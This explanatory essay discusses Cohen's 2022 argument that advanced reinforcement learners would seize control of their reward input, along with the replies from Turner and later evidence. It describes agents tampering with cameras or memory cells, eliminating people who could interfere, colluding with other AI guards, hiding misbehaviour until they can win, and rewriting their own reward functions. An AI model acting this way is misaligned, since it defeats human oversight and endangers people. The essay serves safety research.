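An agent can distinguish between the first two models with a piece of paper, as Cohen explained in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a sheet with a 1 on it in front of the camera, it receives a reward of 1. The camera model predicted 1 and the box model predicted 0.6, so the agent discards the box model, even though the box was working perfectly. No experiment of this kind can give the agent evidence against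 the camera model, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

An interviewer asked whether the designers could hold up some paper themselves during training and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. They would need a way to tell it, such as a button. The camera model can then become "the number the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button", which still fits all the data. The exception makes the camera model slightly more complicated but leaves the box model unchanged. Cohen thought that enough such complications might conceivably make an agent ignore the camera model, and wanted researchers to investigate this. BoMAI's penalty on memory was an earlier attempt to make an unwanted model improbable from the start.

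### Six assumptions

The argument relies on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. For example, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to work out early on what might earn points in each one.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
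3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the box model.
4. It can test the models cheaply.
5. Some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward despite human opposition, and it can find that course of action.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

If the first four assumptions hold, the agent runs the experiment and adopts something like the camera model. The conclusion that people lose also requires the other two.

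The assumptions about planning, bias and cost work together. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the camera model, g the extra reward per step that it could get if that model is true, T the number of steps it cares about, and c the reward it gives up to run the test. As a rough rule, the test is worthwhile if

p · g · T > c.

Suppose the box averages 0.6, so covering the camera with a 1 adds 0.4 reward per step, and running the test reduces total reward by 3. If p is 0.1, the agent should run the test if it cares about more than 75 steps. If p is one in a billion, the threshold rises to 7.5 billion steps, or about 240 years at one step per second.

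Cohen argued in a 2023 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that an agent should test the camera model even if it finds the intended interpretation quite a bit more plausible, as long as it gives up little by testing and has a long horizon. He made an exception for an agent that only plays chess, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a model in which a computer on planet Earth simulates a chess game and somebody could interfere with it. An agent that does varied work in the world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the camera model adds little complexity.

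The inequality also shows that the assumptions depend on each other more than the list suggests, because the test is worthwhile only if the extra reward lasts. If people take the paper away after ten steps, the expected gain at p = 0.1 is only 0.4, which is less than the reward the agent gives up to run the test. An agent that expects to lose control of the camera soon therefore has little reason to test whether controlling it would increase its reward.

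### From one camera to all available energy

Under the camera model, the best possible future is one in which the camera sees a 1 at every step. A sheet of paper would not achieve this, because people would notice, remove it and probably switch the agent off. The interviewers suggested that an agent might find it easier to overwrite the memory cell that stores its reward. Cohen replied that the altered cell is useful only while the computer keeps running, so the agent would still have to stop people from interfering with it.

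The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera and might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. IFLScience's *Google DeepMind Scientist's Paper Finds AI Existential Catastrophe Not Just Possible* reports a cruder example from the paper, in which the agent persuades a human helper to build or steal a robot that replaces the operator and gives the agent high rewards.

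Even without an operator, the agent would face other threats. Cohen and Hutter list asteroids and cosmic rays alongside meddling humans in an October 2022 article in The Conversation. The agent can always use more energy to make damage to the camera a little less likely, but people need some of that energy to grow food. This conflict does not require the agent to be hostile. In an interview quoted in Futurism's *We're Doomed*, Cohen said that he would be extremely uncertain about the outcome in a world with infinite resources, but that finite resources make competition unavoidable. According to the same article, the paper concludes that, if its assumptions hold, a sufficiently advanced agent "would likely intervene in the provision of goal-information, with catastrophic consequences".

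Other AI systems might not be reliable guards. If they are also long-term reward maximisers, the most capable agent can offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them, and the others have no reason to refuse. Cohen expects two equally capable agents to reach a similar arrangement, since a defence against comets would protect both their rewards. Designers could instead build two agents with opposite goals, one trying to drive a reward up and the other down. Cohen considers this unstable, because whichever gains an advantage first, for instance by winning the trust of the people they both talk to, could defeat the other. His argument applies best to guards that maximise a reward of their own, and less to systems that do not, such as an agent that imitates people.

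### Inherited and new premises

The table shows which parts of the argument have precedents in the earlier work.

| Part of the 2022 argument | Precedent | What changed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Past data fit more than one account of reward | Mirror-image environments (2017) and the memory-cell hypothesis (2020) | The agent deliberately runs a test, and the intended account loses |
| The agent may gain by controlling its reward | Causal influence diagrams (2019–2021) | Assumptions about the agent's hypotheses and planning |
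| People are a threat to that control | Introductions to the BoMAI papers | Assumptions about available actions and who wins, and the competition for energy |
| Some designs might escape | Quantilisation and short horizons | An account of how each might fail |

The ambiguity carries over most clearly from the earlier work, but it takes a different form each time. No experiment can distinguish the mirror-image environments of 2017. An experiment could distinguish the memory-cell model from its benign rival, although BoMAI is not designed to run one, and the result would count against the memory-cell model if the reward matched the number the operator typed. With the box and camera, the result would count against the benign model instead, because the agent receives whatever the camera sees.

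The causal diagrams supplied the language of incentives but could not establish the conclusion, because a path in a diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. A diagram also takes the agent's utility as given. If the utility is the number on the box, the camera lies on no path from the agent's action to its utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the camera. If the utility is what the camera sees, such a path exists. The 2022 paper is about which of these diagrams a learning agent would come to act on, which no graphical criterion can determine. The paper therefore needs assumptions about what the agent considers plausible, what it is willing to test, what it can do and whether people can stop it.

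These assumptions depend heavily on the term "sufficiently advanced", and Cohen gives no measure of it. He thought it extremely unlikely that the required level is too high to matter in practice, but plausible that reaching it could take another 80 years.

### An agent that distrusts its camera

The paper test refutes the box model only for an agent that must explain every number it receives. A direct learner of the kind Everitt and colleagues described does not have to, because it treats reward as evidence about a fixed intended reward. If it starts out believing that a covered camera gives no information about the box, it learns nothing from the 1 on the paper.

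That belief has to come from the designers, and the same ambiguity can return in the evidence they choose. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that approximate solutions to *assistance games*, such as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, can fail in a similar way. The person's actions have to reach the agent through some recording device, so the agent could conclude that the person acts either to bring about good results or to get humanlike actions recorded. An agent that adopted the second explanation would take over the recording device. Cohen grants that this explanation may be less plausible to begin with than the camera model, so the argument is weaker here.

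A related ambiguity can arise even when nobody interferes with the recording. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to something else. A person may rate a robot highly for buying cleaning supplies because a clean house usually follows. If the robot treats the supplies as valuable in themselves, it may fill the house with them.

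### Diminishing returns on security

An agent that has almost completely secured its reward can still have reason to take more energy, because a tiny increase in its probability of success can be worth a lot of reward. In Cohen's example, an agent raises its probability of receiving the maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If it gets one unit of reward per second when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, the improvement is worth about 28 million units. The next tenfold reduction in risk is worth about 2.8 million, and the one after that about 280,000.

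The returns diminish but never reach zero. A pure maximiser takes any improvement that does not reduce its reward. Using energy does not reduce its reward unless someone adds a penalty, so the agent has no reason to save effort as people naturally do. Such a penalty would help only if the agent could not falsify it too.

However, extra security can create new risks. Cohen himself says that once things are going extremely well, the agent has less reason to do anything that has never been done before, such as taking its own computer apart, because something might go wrong. The same caution could apply to a huge construction project. If building another layer of defence has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the camera but removes only a one-in-ten-million risk, the agent is better off without it. The agent would therefore stop expanding at some point. The argument doesn't establish whether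 that would happen before people were left without energy, and even an agent that stopped early could already have removed anyone it considered a threat.

The length of the horizon matters more. For an agent that cares only about the next hour, the same reduction in risk is worth about 0.003 units of reward.

### Designs that break an assumption

The paper reviews several approaches that might avoid the problem, and Cohen encourages researchers to look for agents that violate at least one of its assumptions.

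With a short horizon, the test uses up a larger share of the time the agent cares about, and the agent has less time to seize control. But designers have to be careful about what ends the period. If an agent maximises its reward over the next hour, and it can break the clock within an hour and a half so that the end signal never comes, it may gain by doing so. The safe length therefore depends on how long it takes to break the clock, which could be far less than the time it takes to overpower humanity. BoMAI's sealed room adds a physical barrier, so that no available action leads to power outside it.

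Cohen illustrates a weakness of quantilisation with an agent that imitates people. A good imitator is never completely certain what a person would do in a new situation, so it gives a small probability to many actions that no person would take. If one of these is a disastrous plan with a probability of one in a million, an agent that picks from the best trillionth of its options can choose that plan every time, much as a maximiser would, because the plan takes up far more than a trillionth of the distribution. Cohen suggests an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a person would take, and asks for another demonstration when it is unsure.

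He has also designed a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst prediction among the models it still finds plausible. At least one of these models will probably predict a bad result for a drastic new plan, so the agent avoids it. When every option looks bad, a human mentor acts instead. This agent would tend not to put paper over its camera for the first time, even if the expected benefit were large. Its safety depends on including enough models, and too much pessimism would stop it from improving on its mentor.

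Cohen prefers that developers use only imitation, because no human has ever taken over the world and an accurate imitator would not either. In their article, he and Hutter also suggest that governments could ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include humans.

### Whether training produces reward seekers

All of this concerns an agent that chooses its actions to maximise reward. In July 2022, a month before the paper came out, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) that training will probably not produce such an agent. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers reward to the completed task when it can have only one of them.

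Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to repeat what it just did by strengthening the computations that led to it, which are probably about rubbish and bins. The robot may later discover that the button causes the reinforcement. But its training has never strengthened choices aimed at pressing the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it. The robot may even have a reason to avoid the button, because if pressing it would make the robot care about buttons instead, less rubbish would end up in the bin. The aware agent in Everitt and colleagues' work protects its reward function for the same reason.

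Turner also answers two arguments for the opposite view. The first is that training selects agents with high reward. It does, but it selects equally for whatever goes along with reward in training, such as reaching the bin. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet most people do not make that their main aim. The second argument is that some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. The proofs require the agent to explore very widely, and a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

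Turner accepts that AIXI would kill people and then maximise its reward signal for ever, but doubts that anything trained in practice approaches AIXI. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a learned model of the world. Much of the formal work on tampering, including BoMAI, concerns agents that plan with such a model, so the essay does not directly refute it.

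An agent with goals other than reward might still seek power rather than leave people in control. In a footnote to the essay, Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope remarks that the robot would probably seek control of the button anyway, to prevent anyone from changing its values in ways it would not endorse.

### Cohen's replies

When the podcast's hosts put Turner's argument to him, Cohen first replied that the two sides use the word "reward" differently. He uses it to mean whatever the agent is trying to maximise, and the agent may be unsure what that is. In his terms, an agent that wants only to win at chess is convinced that its reward comes from winning. The important question is whether the agent learns about its goal from observations while it acts. An agent playing a series of new video games, for example, has to watch the score to find out what it should do, and a physical process delivers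 that score. An assistant that learns what to do from remarks such as "that's great" could likewise interfere with what its microphone picks up.

He also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any human without trying to. He considers evolution a poor comparison because it is slow and responds only to what has actually happened. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could generate imaginary cases of this kind and correct the policy in advance.

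These replies work best for agents that must keep learning what they are supposed to do. They are less convincing for a policy that developers train and then deploy without further feedback, because it may have settled on a goal that only coincided with reward in training. Cohen expects agents that stop seeing reward to be of limited use in some settings, and he thinks an agent that is wrongly certain about its goal will be less capable. Both are predictions about which systems will be useful, and neither follows from the theory of reward maximisation.

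Langlois and Everitt's comparison of four learning methods showed that the choice of algorithm also matters. The 2024 forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which algorithms treat reward as their target. It contrasts Turner's view with that of the writer gwern, who argued that a broad range of algorithms do.

### Evidence since 2022

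Turner had argued that an agent would learn to care about ordinary things before it understood reward. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. In December 2025 Turner therefore withdrew this argument and said he considered reward optimisation more likely than he had in 2022. He still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously. To disprove this prediction, a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, without being told to, and try to influence the reward signal itself.

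Most cheating by current models is gaming, which does not meet this standard. A model that writes the expected answers into its code may be exploiting a weak test without caring about the number the test produces. The rare cases in which Denison and colleagues' models rewrote their own reward function come closer to meeting it. Anthropic, which published that work, compares this to hacking into an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it meets the standard, since "to get a higher reward" may just be a loose way of saying "to do well".

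Current systems also provide only indirect evidence about Cohen's conclusion. He expects a sufficiently advanced agent to do nothing that looks bad until it can win, because people would otherwise shut it down. An agent that tampers openly is therefore not yet the kind he describes, and one that behaves well could be safe or could be waiting until it can win. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had not secured lasting control over their score, and investigators could reconstruct what they had done.
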